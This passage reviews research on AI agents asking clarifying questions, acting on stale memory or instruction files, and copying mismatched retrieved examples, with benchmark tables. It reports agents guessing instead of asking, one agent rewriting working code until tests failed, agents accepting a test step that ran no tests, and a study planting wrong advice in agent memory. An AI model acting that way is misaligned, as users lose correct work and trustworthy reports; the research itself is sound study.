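Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and a version of WebShop with details removed from the requests. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It needs no confidence threshold, but someone still has to value outcomes and interruptions on a common scale. The researchers set these values themselves, making a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess.

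The calculation fails when the agent doesn't notice a second reading. If the robot overlooks the other container of soup, it sets p to 100%, and the expected loss becomes 0 × 40 = 0, so it won't ask, however valuable the soup is. Several of Dong and colleagues' tests avoid this problem by giving the agent the full list of possibilities, such as 100 animals, 15 diseases or three flights, but users don't normally supply such a list.

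### Noisy ToolBench and Ask-when-Needed

For *Learning to Ask*, an early study of unclear instructions, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) had ten volunteers write 1,000 requests for 100 online services, then sorted the faulty ones into four categories. Most of these lacked a needed value, like "Set an alarm to wake me up" with no time. Others had an ambiguous reference, contained an error such as a wrong password, or asked for something the tools couldn't do. The team then added these flaws to 200 sound instructions to make the Noisy ToolBench benchmark.

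Their remedy, Ask-when-Needed, is a prompt that adds a step before each tool call. The model compares the instruction with the tool's documentation and decides whether it has enough correct information. If it doesn't, it asks the user and makes the call only once it has enough. The table gives GPT-4o's results, in percent, with a standard step-by-step prompt and with Ask-when-Needed added.

| Flaw | Share of faulty requests | Right question, standard | Right question, added prompt | Right final answer, standard | Right final answer, added prompt |
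|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing value | 56.0 | 52 | 90 | 34 | 36 |
| Several referents | 11.3 | 18 | 80 | 16 | 30 |
| Error | 17.3 | 12 | 60 | 10 | 32 |
| Beyond the tools | 15.3 | 10 | 92 | not measured | not measured |

(For requests beyond the tools, the right response is to tell the user so.)

The prompt made GPT-4o much better at asking questions, but its success rate rose less. When values were missing, the agent's rate of asking the right question rose by 38 percentage points, but its rate of correct final answers rose by only 2, which probably represents one task. After the user replies, the agent still has to make the correct call and use the result.

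GPT-4o also asked between 0.46 and 0.70 irrelevant or repeated questions per task in the first three categories. On 200 clear instructions, its success rate fell from 54% to 51%, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues don't report how many questions it asked on these, so the prompt may have made it ask needless questions without making it fail.

Some models seem able to ask but don't by default. OpenAI's o3-mini never asked the right question with the standard prompt, but asked it in 78% of the missing-value tasks with Ask-when-Needed.

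### Household and cooking tasks

A year earlier, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, had tried to correct for overconfident models by calibrating their requests for help. In their system, KnowNo, the language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". It then reads off the model's confidence f(x)_y in each option y, given the situation x, and keeps the set

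C(x) = {y : f(x)_y ≥ 1 − q̂}

If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the user to choose.

The researchers set q̂ using about 400 example situations with known answers. If they want to keep the right option in at least 85% of new cases, they choose a cut-off low enough to keep it in slightly more than 85% of the examples. A model that often has little confidence in the right option gets a lower cut-off, so the robot asks more often. This gives some protection against overlooked readings, because the examples show how often the model misses them.

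The guarantee holds only if new tasks come from the same distribution as the examples and the user answers correctly. It also doesn't prevent needless questions. In a real kitchen, a robot using KnowNo asked for help in 67% of tasks and completed 76%, compared with 51% completed without help. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5 in a test without the physical robot, the system still met its target but asked for help in 86% of cases.

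Ivanova and colleagues tested whether KnowNo and similar methods make a robot ask at the right time. Their dataset, AmbiK, has 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions that differ by a few words, one clear and one ambiguous. The robot should ask if the ambiguity concerns the user's preferences, as with the mugs. It should work out the answer itself if common sense or basic safety settles the matter, such as which plate can go in the microwave.

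None of the methods could tell these cases apart. KnowNo never asked with GPT-4, and with Llama-3-8B it asked on 50% of the preference tasks and 52% of the clear ones. Another method with Llama-2-7B asked almost every time. Across all combinations of method and model, the rate of asking was at most 2 percentage points higher for preference tasks than for clear ones. The models are old, though, and the experiments didn't measure how much an answer would have improved the robot's success.

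More recent work suggests that an agent can ask fewer needless questions without missing necessary ones. In *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (2026), a smart-home agent handled only 43% of clear tasks correctly because it kept asking the user about things it could have worked out. A new method, which checks each proposed action against the state of the home, raised this to 71%. On ambiguous tasks, the agent correctly asked 75% of the time with or without the method. The benchmark has only 50 tasks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

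### Web tasks

According to *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), standard web benchmarks, including WebArena and WebShop, assume complete requests, so they can't measure how well agents handle ambiguous ones. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore modifies WebShop, removing details such as colour and material from half of the requests and leaving the rest complete. Researchers can then count both the questions an agent failed to ask and those it didn't need to ask.

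Success rates can hide a failure to ask. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that use websites while receiving images from a first-person camera. Four models each attempted 28 tasks with an ambiguous request, and 78 of the 112 runs ended in success. The researchers then examined what each successful agent knew when it selected an item. In 69 of the 78 runs, at least two plausible readings still called for different choices. Only three agents had received a clarifying reply, and in another three runs the available evidence settled the question. (The other three were unclear.)

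Most of these successes were therefore guesses. If each request had two equally likely readings, an agent that always guessed would succeed about half the time. The rate was 70%, perhaps because the intended item was often the more obvious one. The same agents would do worse for users who wanted the less obvious item.

Guessing fails when a task has too many possible answers. In *AmbiBench* (2026), a test of agents on mobile apps, AutoGLM completed 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions and none with ambiguous ones. A weaker agent that could ask the user questions completed 26.2% of tasks with incomplete instructions.

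### Software work

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten 500 real bug reports so that they lacked important details. In one experiment, each agent received either the full report or the short one and could question a simulated user. The table gives the percentage of short reports on which the agent failed to ask ("missed") and of full reports on which it asked ("needless"). The neutral prompt mentions that the agent can ask if anything is unclear, while the strong prompt tells it that asking is critical to success.

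| Model | Neutral: missed | Neutral: needless | Strong: missed | Strong: needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 8 | 18 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 | 0 | 10 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97 | 0 | 66 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31 | 30 | 94 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 | 46 | 6 | 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 asked more of the necessary questions under the strong prompt without also asking more unnecessary ones. Llama 3.1 asked about nearly everything, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

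Answers helped every model. In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask questions about the short reports. Claude Sonnet 4 then succeeded 89% as often as it did with full reports, and Llama 3.1 succeeded 54% as often. Asking raised success rates by up to 74% in relative terms, compared with using the same short reports without asking.

The agents asked how the software should behave and which files to change. They could have found the files by exploring the code. Knowing the file locations raised DeepSeek-v2's success rate from 4.6% to 13.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4's only from 60.8% to 67.2%, probably because Claude is better at finding files itself.

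Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions that agents chose to ask in their first three turns, but some gaps appear later. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps that mostly emerge during the work. For example, a user asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a racing database, and the agent finds no definition of "quick" there. It can then ask a simulated colleague what "quick" means.

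The table shows how often the agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts, both when it has all the information and when it has to ask for it. It also shows the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolved and the share of its questions that addressed a gap. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Model | Full information | Must ask | Gaps resolved | Useful questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
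| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 |
| Programming | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 |

Success drops sharply partly because the agent has to resolve every gap. If it has an independent 60% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it has a 13% chance of resolving all four in one attempt (0.6⁴) and a 34% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. Trinh and colleagues also selected tasks that models could almost never complete without asking, so the table overstates how often a missing answer would make an ordinary task fail.

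Exploring and asking depend on each other. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had to explore to discover what it needed to ask. When it could ask questions but couldn't inspect the databases, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%.

### Does asking hand the work back to the user?

People use agents to save effort, and answering each question takes back some of the effort saved. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask questions, Llama 3.1 averaged 2.6 per task, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 4.0 and Qwen 3 Coder averaged 6.0. Llama's questions were too general to get much information. Claude Sonnet 4 got almost as much information as Qwen with a third fewer questions, because it searched the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there.

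The published percentages for HiL-Bench suggest that Claude Opus 4.6 asked at least four questions per database task on average. Just over half of these were useful, compared with about a quarter on programming tasks. Some of the others may have been reasonable, since the simulated colleague dismisses any question that doesn't match a gap on its list.

Trinh and colleagues found that training can reduce the waste. They rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for resolving gaps and keeping its questions relevant. It improved at both and completed more tasks, and the gains carried over between database work and programming. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which missing details most affect success and trains the agent to ask about those.

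Counting questions doesn't distinguish quick, necessary ones from tedious, avoidable ones. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits the number of questions and penalizes those with little expected value more heavily. If a judge rates a question's value v out of 10, the penalty for avoidability is 1 − v/10, so a question rated 9 adds 0.1 and one rated 2 adds 0.8. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people take time to recover from a badly timed interruption, so c in the ask-or-act rule also varies during the day.

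The users in both software benchmarks are language models that have the missing information and reply immediately. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that real users may be less cooperative. Asking a question causes more delay and yields a less useful answer when the user is in a meeting or hasn't yet decided how the software should behave.

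## Guidance that has gone out of date

A robot that asks which mug to use can store the answer so that it needn't ask again. If the ceramic mug later breaks, the stored answer becomes wrong although not a word of it has changed. Staleness is therefore a relation between a text and a date. A text m from time t_0 is stale at a later time t if

m was right at t_0 and m is wrong at t

Proofreading can't reveal that a guide is out of date. Whoever wrote it knew the job, and it may have worked many times. Searches also keep finding it because its topic is still relevant. Many memory stores represent each text as a list of numbers and return the texts closest to the question. This similarity depends on the texts' content, not their dates.

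*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) gives the example of a store that contains "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and a later record that puts the cyclist at TotalEnergies. Both records match a question about his current team roughly equally well. On 468 real facts that had changed, similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time.

Stale guidance seems to be common in software work, where agents read a project's instruction file at the start of each session. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of these files had never changed after their first version. Another survey flagged references to missing code in the instruction files of 23% of 356 public repositories. Files go stale even in busy projects. After the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the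 React library, one instruction file still listed version 18 for 13 days.

### An outdated wiki at Amazon

In March 2026, Amazon's retail engineers reviewed several recent outages of the company's website. Amazon said in a statement that only one incident involved AI tools, and that in this case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and described the cause as a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far.

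The press account was broader. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes the retail site's crashes to the wiki advice in its headline. Relaying reporting by the Financial Times and CNBC, the article describes four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage. It adds that an internal document first listed changes made with generative AI as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that this reference disappeared before the meeting. Neither account identifies the outage that followed the wiki advice, so it is unclear whether it was the six-hour one.

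Amazon hasn't said what the advice was. Since the tool inferred it, the wiki may never have stated it outright. The tool also gave the engineer a new answer instead of the old page, and this may have hidden signs of the page's age.

### Explicit replacement and implicit invalidation

The Sagan records are a case of explicit replacement, in which a new record contradicts an old one about the same thing. In implicit invalidation, a change elsewhere makes the old record wrong, and no record says so. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, define it by two conditions. The first is

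m_n ⊨_K ¬v_o(a)

Here v_o(a) is the old belief about some attribute a of the user, such as their home or health, and m_n is a new message that rules the belief out, given general knowledge K. The second condition is that no message after the original one explicitly denies or corrects the belief.

A new message that shows a stored record is out of date may concern the same attribute as the record. For example, a user recorded as living in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The message may instead concern a linked attribute. If a user who cycles to work says they have broken a leg, the message is about health, but it also means the assistant's record of their commute is wrong for now.

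Chao and colleagues built 400 such scenarios and hid the two messages in up to 150,000 tokens (word fragments) of other conversation. Each scenario has three questions. In the cycling case, the first asks whether the user still cycles to work. The second assumes that they do and asks for a bike maintenance plan. The third asks for a commute plan without mentioning the bike or the leg. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

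| System | Notices: same | Notices: linked | Rejects premise: same | Rejects premise: linked | Applies: same | Applies: linked | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
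| LightMem | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMEM | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 68.0 |

(LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems that run on GPT-4o-mini.)

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually notices the change when asked about it directly, but it goes along with most questions that assume the old state. The test based on those questions is strict, because an assistant fails if it gives sound advice on bike maintenance without mentioning the leg. Strictness is less likely to explain the gap between noticing a change and applying it. Qwen3.5-27B recognises 76% of the changes to the same attribute but plans accordingly in only 39% of cases.

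LightMem's failures come mostly from how it uses the evidence it finds. Its search found the new message for 77.5% of the direct questions, but it answered 56% of those wrongly. When the new message first arrived, LightMem recalled three memories to compare with it. These included the old message 60.5% of the time, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those old memories for an update.

Some of the intended answers are debatable. In one scenario, a user mentions finding a bark scorpion in their boot during relentless dry heat. The assistant should infer that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they might just be on holiday.

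### Old and new versions side by side

Murshed's benchmark tests only explicit replacement. It contains 892 Wikidata facts about people and organisations whose team, employer or office changed between 2010 and 2020. The reported results use 468 of them. A model receives five records from the store and answers a question about the current state. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the current version came first, and the percentage that each of two models answered correctly with and without dates on the records.

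| What the store returns | Current version first | Qwen2.5-14B, no dates | GLM-4.6, no dates | Qwen2.5-14B, dates | GLM-4.6, dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All versions, by similarity | 46.4 | 55.8 | 61.1 | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| All versions, newer of the top two first | 92.5 | 32.9 | 67.7 | 95.7 | 94.4 |
| All versions, matched by name, newest first | 98.9 | 32.7 | 68.4 | 98.3 | 95.7 |
| The same, with old versions overwritten | 98.9 | 98.3 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 97.2 |

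The last two methods put the same record first for every question. They differ only in the other four records, yet Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy differs by 65.6 points between them when the records have no dates. Without dates, a model can't determine which of two contradictory statements is newer, and adding dates removes nearly all of the problem. A model may rely on the order of undated statements, since showing the re-sorted records in reverse turned a 22.9-point loss for Qwen into a 13.9-point gain.

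Dates may work less well when the old version is also the familiar one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) numbered records chronologically and told the models that higher-numbered records replace lower-numbered ones. They gave each model four statements, including the current fact, then replaced an unrelated statement with the obsolete version of that fact. Over 74 questions, accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 new errors, the models gave the obsolete answer.

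The facts in that test are invented, though. It lists Thomas Kyd as the current author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and Pierre Beaumarchais, who really wrote it, as the obsolete one. The models may have relied more on what they learned in training than on the numbering. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations.

*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) comes closer to testing agents because its models choose an action, such as which room to book, though they still only read fixed text and call no real tools. In one set of 150 scenarios, a stale note is the only information about the user's preference, and models of all four sizes follow it at least 92% of the time. This is hardly a failing, since nothing indicates to the models that the note is stale.

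In the other 150 scenarios, the prompt also contains the current value from an authoritative source. The table gives percentages for Qwen3 models, with sizes in billions of parameters. The first two columns show how often each model followed the stale note, and the other three show its accuracy in a separate comparison of ways to present the conflict.

| Size | Plain stale note | Stale note made to look newest | Items unmarked | Sources and dates added | Stale note removed |
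|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 19 | 63 | 49 | 79 | 95 |
| 1.7 | 0 | 72 | 43 | 72 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 93 | 37 | 90 | 100 |
| 8 | 0 | 100 | 41 | 95 | 100 |

The larger models ignore a plain stale note but follow one that looks newer than the current value, even by a single day. A separate test showed that they read the dates correctly, so they were applying a sensible rule to a false date. Such dates could easily arise in practice. If a program summarises an old wiki page today and stamps the summary with today's date, the agent can't tell from that date when the information was last right.

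### Agents with outdated instruction files

Two studies put agents to work in code repositories with out-of-date instructions, a setting that MIRAGE's changed environments don't include.

In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) found three stale lines in active projects. One was an instruction to test part of the pyflow project with the command `pytest tests/ifds`, although the tests had moved to another folder. The researchers planted small bugs and ran two models on 22 repair tasks with the line left stale, corrected or removed, for 732 runs.

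Agents ran the stale test command in 78 of 80 runs. They still fixed the bug in nearly every run, so success rates alone would show no harm. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two more tool calls with the stale command than with the corrected one, an increase of a third. With the command removed, it had to work out how to run the tests, which took about as many calls overall as having the stale command. By this measure, the stale command was about as useful as no command.

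The failure was also easy to miss. The command ran no tests because the old folder no longer existed, but the agents passed its output through another program that reported success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check of the repair ran no tests. No agent corrected the instruction file, so the next agent would read the same line.

A stale coding convention doesn't produce an error message, as a wrong folder eventually does. Xu and Wu built 40 small projects whose instruction file specified one convention, such as reporting messages with "print", while all the existing code used another, such as "logging". Claude Code, Anthropic's software agent, and Codex CLI each added a feature to every project twice. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote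 working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the instruction file and the code reach the model. The harness presents the instruction file as orders, while the code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to rank lower so that planted text can't redirect them. When Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's own instructions that gave existing code priority over documentation, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and all the tests passed.

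However, the file was the outdated source in every project. When a team has just adopted a new convention, its file is correct and its code is old, and the same sentence would presumably make agents keep the old convention. An agent can't tell from the conflict alone whether the file or the code is out of date, so obeying the file is not obviously a mistake when the user hasn't said which takes priority.

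The newest documentation can also be wrong for a project that uses an older version of the software. *BeyondSWE* (2026) describes an agent that had to repair a project tied to old versions of Django, a web framework. The agent assumed that a newer Django setting applied, searched for evidence of it and used a modern pattern, without first checking which version the project had installed.

Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test for websites, which would give an agent a guide to an older design and have it use one of the newer designs that Ishmam and Marino recreated. Each design would need its own no-guidance baseline because the designs also differ in difficulty. The oldest pages are often harder to navigate by sight, but their simpler code can make them easier for agents that read text.

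### Revising records when new evidence arrives

The simplest remedy is to overwrite the old record. In Murshed's main test, a program that did this by matching full names exactly put the current version first 97.2% of the time, but only because every record contained the subject's full name. When later records used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, the figure fell to 16.9% because the program could no longer match records that described the same fact. A method that matched short names approximately, in both the records and the question, reached 83.1%.

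CUPMEM, the prototype from Chao and colleagues, also looks for implicit conflicts. It extracts possible changes to the user's situation from each new conversation. It then collects old records about the same attribute, records in areas that the change might affect, and a few others that resemble the new evidence. A language model labels each one as still valid, stale, replaced or unknown. Later answers may treat only the valid records as current, and when a value is unknown, the system does not fall back on the old one.

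This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 55.2%. Most of the gain is in noticing changes and rejecting false premises. On questions that require the model to apply a change unprompted, CUPMEM scores 32% and 43%, well below Gemini's 71% and 55%. CUPMEM also depends on a fixed list of areas of a user's life, which wouldn't cover a project's test commands.

Revision can also fail at later stages. Murshed tested existing memory systems on 150 facts. Graphiti marked the old record as invalid in 157 of 179 replacements, but its default search ignored the marks, so the current version came first only 34.7% of the time. Using the marks in the search raised this to 83.3%. A version of the ERASE method running on a small model deleted facts about people whom the new record didn't mention. Its search results then contained no version of 13.3% of the facts.

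More basically, something has to prompt the system to revise its guidance. If the tests move and nobody records the move in the agent's memory, the system has nothing to compare with the old command.

### Tracking what depends on what

Other records may also depend on a wrong one, as when a tool infers advice from a wiki. Truth maintenance systems, from classical AI in the 1970s, handled this by recording the reasons for each conclusion and retracting it when a reason failed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply the idea to notes in ordinary language.

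Suppose an agent has recorded that Hotel X has rooms, concluded that it suits the trip and decided to book it. PACMI stores these as a chain. When the agent learns that the hotel is sold out, a language model compares this news with the old records and marks the room record as superseded. PACMI then follows the links from that record, marking the conclusion "needs verification" and the decision "historical only". A similar note that doesn't depend on the room record stays active. PACMI deletes nothing, so the agent can still answer questions about what it used to believe. It answered 100% of such questions correctly with PACMI, compared with 42% for a method that rewrote old records in place.

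In a test where the model only answered questions, PACMI made 3 errors on 100 cases with 300 questions, and the best alternative made 29. PACMI used 400 extra model calls, compared with 100 for the alternative, or about 12 more calls for each error avoided.

The links contributed less than this suggests. With propagation along the links switched off, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case has only six old records, and the model nearly always saw the new evidence anyway. Most of the benefit came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes a superseded fact. Without that step, the system made 50 errors on the 100 questions with false premises, up from 3.

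The researchers also recorded by hand which old notes led to which conclusions. In practice, a program would have to identify these links, and each one it missed would leave an outdated conclusion active. Wang and colleagues propose testing how quickly the results worsen as links go missing.

### Checking before acting

An agent can also leave its records as they are and check the relevant ones just before it acts. This catches changes that nobody recorded in its memory, provided the agent has access to a current source and checks the right records.

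*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tests models in a two-turn script, without a live environment. The model inherits six one-line memories, can look up the sources of two, and then chooses a business action. One memory warns against repeating a discount that had hurt customer retention. In the stale version of the scenario, a later record has withdrawn that warning.

The six models in the main experiment, from the Claude and GPT-5.6 families, looked up the warning's source in only about 20% of runs, compared with the 33% expected from picking two memories at random. When the warning was stale, they obeyed it in 116 of 150 runs. They had little trouble using the correction once they saw it, since all 32 runs in which they chose to check the warning ended in the right decision. When Nakayashiki replaced one of the models' two chosen lookups with the warning's source,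 right decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

With a budget of four lookups, the models reached the warning 88.7% of the time, so the problem is mainly what they prioritize when lookups are scarce. Their priorities may even be reasonable on average, if warnings rarely go out of date.

The rule for when to ask a user applies to checks too. If the subject of a record changes at a constant rate λ, the probability that a record of age t is stale is 1 − e^(−λt). With L as the cost of acting on a stale record and c as the cost of a check, checking pays if

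(1 − e^(−λt))L > c

A record whose subject changes at a rate of 0.1 per month has a 45% chance of being stale after six months. An agent can work out a record's age from its date, but it still has to estimate how fast the subject changes and how much harm a mistake would do. This may be why models didn't check the stale warning more often when Nakayashiki showed the date of the latest source record beside every memory.

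A one-sentence rule telling the models to prefer checking memories that state a limit on one of the options raised the number of right decisions from 16 out of 150 to all 150. The memory store in that test contained three such limits, and the outdated one happened to block the most tempting option. If a recommendation had been outdated instead, the same rule would have directed the checks to the wrong records.

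## Retrieved examples that do not fit the task

An accurate, up-to-date stored record can still mislead an agent if it describes a different task. Suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen has to cool a tomato and put it on the table. Its memory has no record of cooling a tomato, but it has a record of successfully heating one and putting it on the table. The two tasks share most of their words and steps, so a search is likely to return the heating record, and an agent that copies it will fail.

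### How an agent retrieves an example

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, describe the procedure in general terms. After each task, the agent can store the task description q and its execution e, which is the trajectory or other output it produced. After N tasks, the memory is

D = {(q_1, e_1), …, (q_N, e_N)}

When a new task q arrives, an embedding model turns its description into a vector (a list of numbers). The system compares this vector v(q) with the vectors of the stored tasks, often by cosine similarity:

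sim(q, q_i) = v(q) · v(q_i) / (‖v(q)‖ ‖v(q_i)‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The system puts the K most similar records into the model's context as worked examples, and the model attempts the task. The system then decides whether to store the new attempt, and the cycle repeats.

Memory designs differ in what they store and what they embed. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in the survey *From Storage to Experience*, distinguish memories that keep raw trajectories from those that keep a critique of each one and those that keep rules drawn from many. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, embed the start of the agent's first observation along with the instruction, so the same goal in two different rooms produces two different vectors.

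Cosine similarity doesn't measure whether the old solution would work on the new task. A search for the K nearest records also returns K records even if none is close. *STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a minimum similarity and gives the agent no memory if every record falls below it. This keeps out irrelevant records, but the heated tomato example would probably still score above the minimum.

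### Reuse and copying

Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembles the task in a retrieved record, the more the agent's output resembles the output in that record. They call this the experience-following property. They measured it in three agents, running mostly on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies network attacks from traffic. For the health-record agent, they measured output similarity with a code-plagiarism detector.

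Some of this correlation is expected, since similar tasks usually have similar right answers. A second experiment gives better evidence of copying. The researchers kept the driving agent's retrieved examples but replaced the agent's own planned paths in them with correct ones. The agent immediately did better, so the stored outputs must have been influencing its new ones.

Following a past example is useful when the example is correct and fits the task, because the agent doesn't have to work out the solution again. Otherwise the agent repeats a mistake or applies the wrong solution. Chen et al. (2024) call this problem "path dependence", where an agent given saved skills as examples blindly repeats its earlier successes and doesn't adapt to the new situation. They blamed systems that never revise a skill after storing it, and designed AutoManual to keep revising its rules.

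### Mismatched, copied and re-created errors

If the agent copies the heating record and puts the tomato in the microwave, it has followed a mismatched example. The record contains no error, and deleting it would hurt the agent's performance on its next heating task.

Suppose the memory does contain a record of a cooling task, but the agent in it put an apple on the table without cooling it, and an evaluator wrongly accepted the result. If another agent follows this record and skips the same step, it has copied the error. If the system also stores the new attempt, later searches can find two bad records. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation.

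An error can also come back after someone has deleted it. Suppose the system distils rules from its trajectories, and one rule wrongly says that food on the table counts as cooled. The agent follows the rule on several tasks. A maintainer then deletes the rule but leaves the trajectories in memory. The next time the system reads those trajectories for lessons, it finds the same missing step in all of them and may write the same rule again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction, and its path is

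old rule → trajectory → retrieved records → new rule

A better search could prevent the mismatch, and a better evaluator could have kept the apple record out of memory, but neither would remove trajectories that a rule influenced before it was deleted.

### Examples from the wrong task

In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, Zhu and colleagues found a case much like the tomato example. A similarity search can match tasks such as melting one metal and freezing another, even though they need opposite actions. An existing agent framework with an ordinary memory scored −100 on a family of tasks that an agent without memory solved.

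The STRATA system links records whose operations are opposites. When it retrieves one, it also shows the agent the other, with a warning not to confuse the two. These links raised the average ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to 96.7. Unlike Fu and colleagues' warning about tile counts, STRATA's warning specifies what the agent is likely to confuse.

However, the test has only 23 tasks, so two tasks going from −100 to 100 would account for almost the whole gain. STRATA also recognises only two pairs of opposites, heat/cool and create/delete, so it would not catch the error if a shopping agent had to return an item but retrieved a record of buying one.

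Sometimes a record fits the task but not the commands that the environment accepts. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents records of ten past successes for each of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld. The success rate fell from 72.4% without the records to 20.1% with them for Qwen2.5-14B, and from 87.3% to 69.4% for Qwen2.5-72B. The records came from an older version of the test that used a different form for some commands, so they were outdated as well as poorly matched.

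Rewriting 19 of 877 lines in the current format raised the two models' scores to 82.1% and 88.1%. The smaller model still scored only 23.1% when the researchers cut the uncorrected examples to about an eighth of their length, so length was not its main problem. It scored higher with freshly recorded trajectories (79.9%) than with none. The old examples were therefore mostly sound, but a few outdated commands lowered the smaller model's score by 52 points.

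In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) examined when agents start to follow a bad memory. They wrote plausible but wrong advice for WebArena tasks, referring to real buttons and links on each site. Five models followed it at the first step in 63% to 72% of cases. On the tasks where Qwen3.5-27B complied, its success rate fell from 49.0% without the memory to 23.5% with it. The weakest model, Gemma-4-E4B, complied almost as often but fell only from 23.4% to 21.3%, since it had fewer successes to lose.

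The researchers chose these 77 tasks because memory changed the outcome for at least one of two Qwen models, so the losses are probably larger than on ordinary tasks. They also tried a stricter relevance threshold on 684 tasks, using memories that the system generated itself. With the stricter threshold, Qwen3.5-27B went from a gain of 1.7 points to a loss of 1.7, and a smaller model's loss grew slightly. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, but neither suggests that a stricter threshold solves the problem.

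### Choosing what to store

Xiong and colleagues tested four policies for adding records, starting each agent with 100 to 180 examples. The fixed policy adds nothing, and the add-all policy stores every attempt. The other two use selective addition, in which a judge decides whether to store each attempt. The coarse judge is a language model, and the strict judge compares the attempt with the known correct answer. The table gives success rates in percent and the final number of records.

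| Policy | Health records | Records | Driving | Records | Network attacks | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 16.89 | 100 | 40.53 | 180 | 60.25 | 100 |
| Add all | 13.04 | 2,411 | 32.48 | 2,125 | 60.00 | 1,300 |
| Coarse judge | 31.35 | 1,881 | 37.03 | 1,161 | 60.67 | 1,083 |
| Strict judge | 38.86 | 1,012 | 50.94 | 1,178 | 63.33 | 860 |

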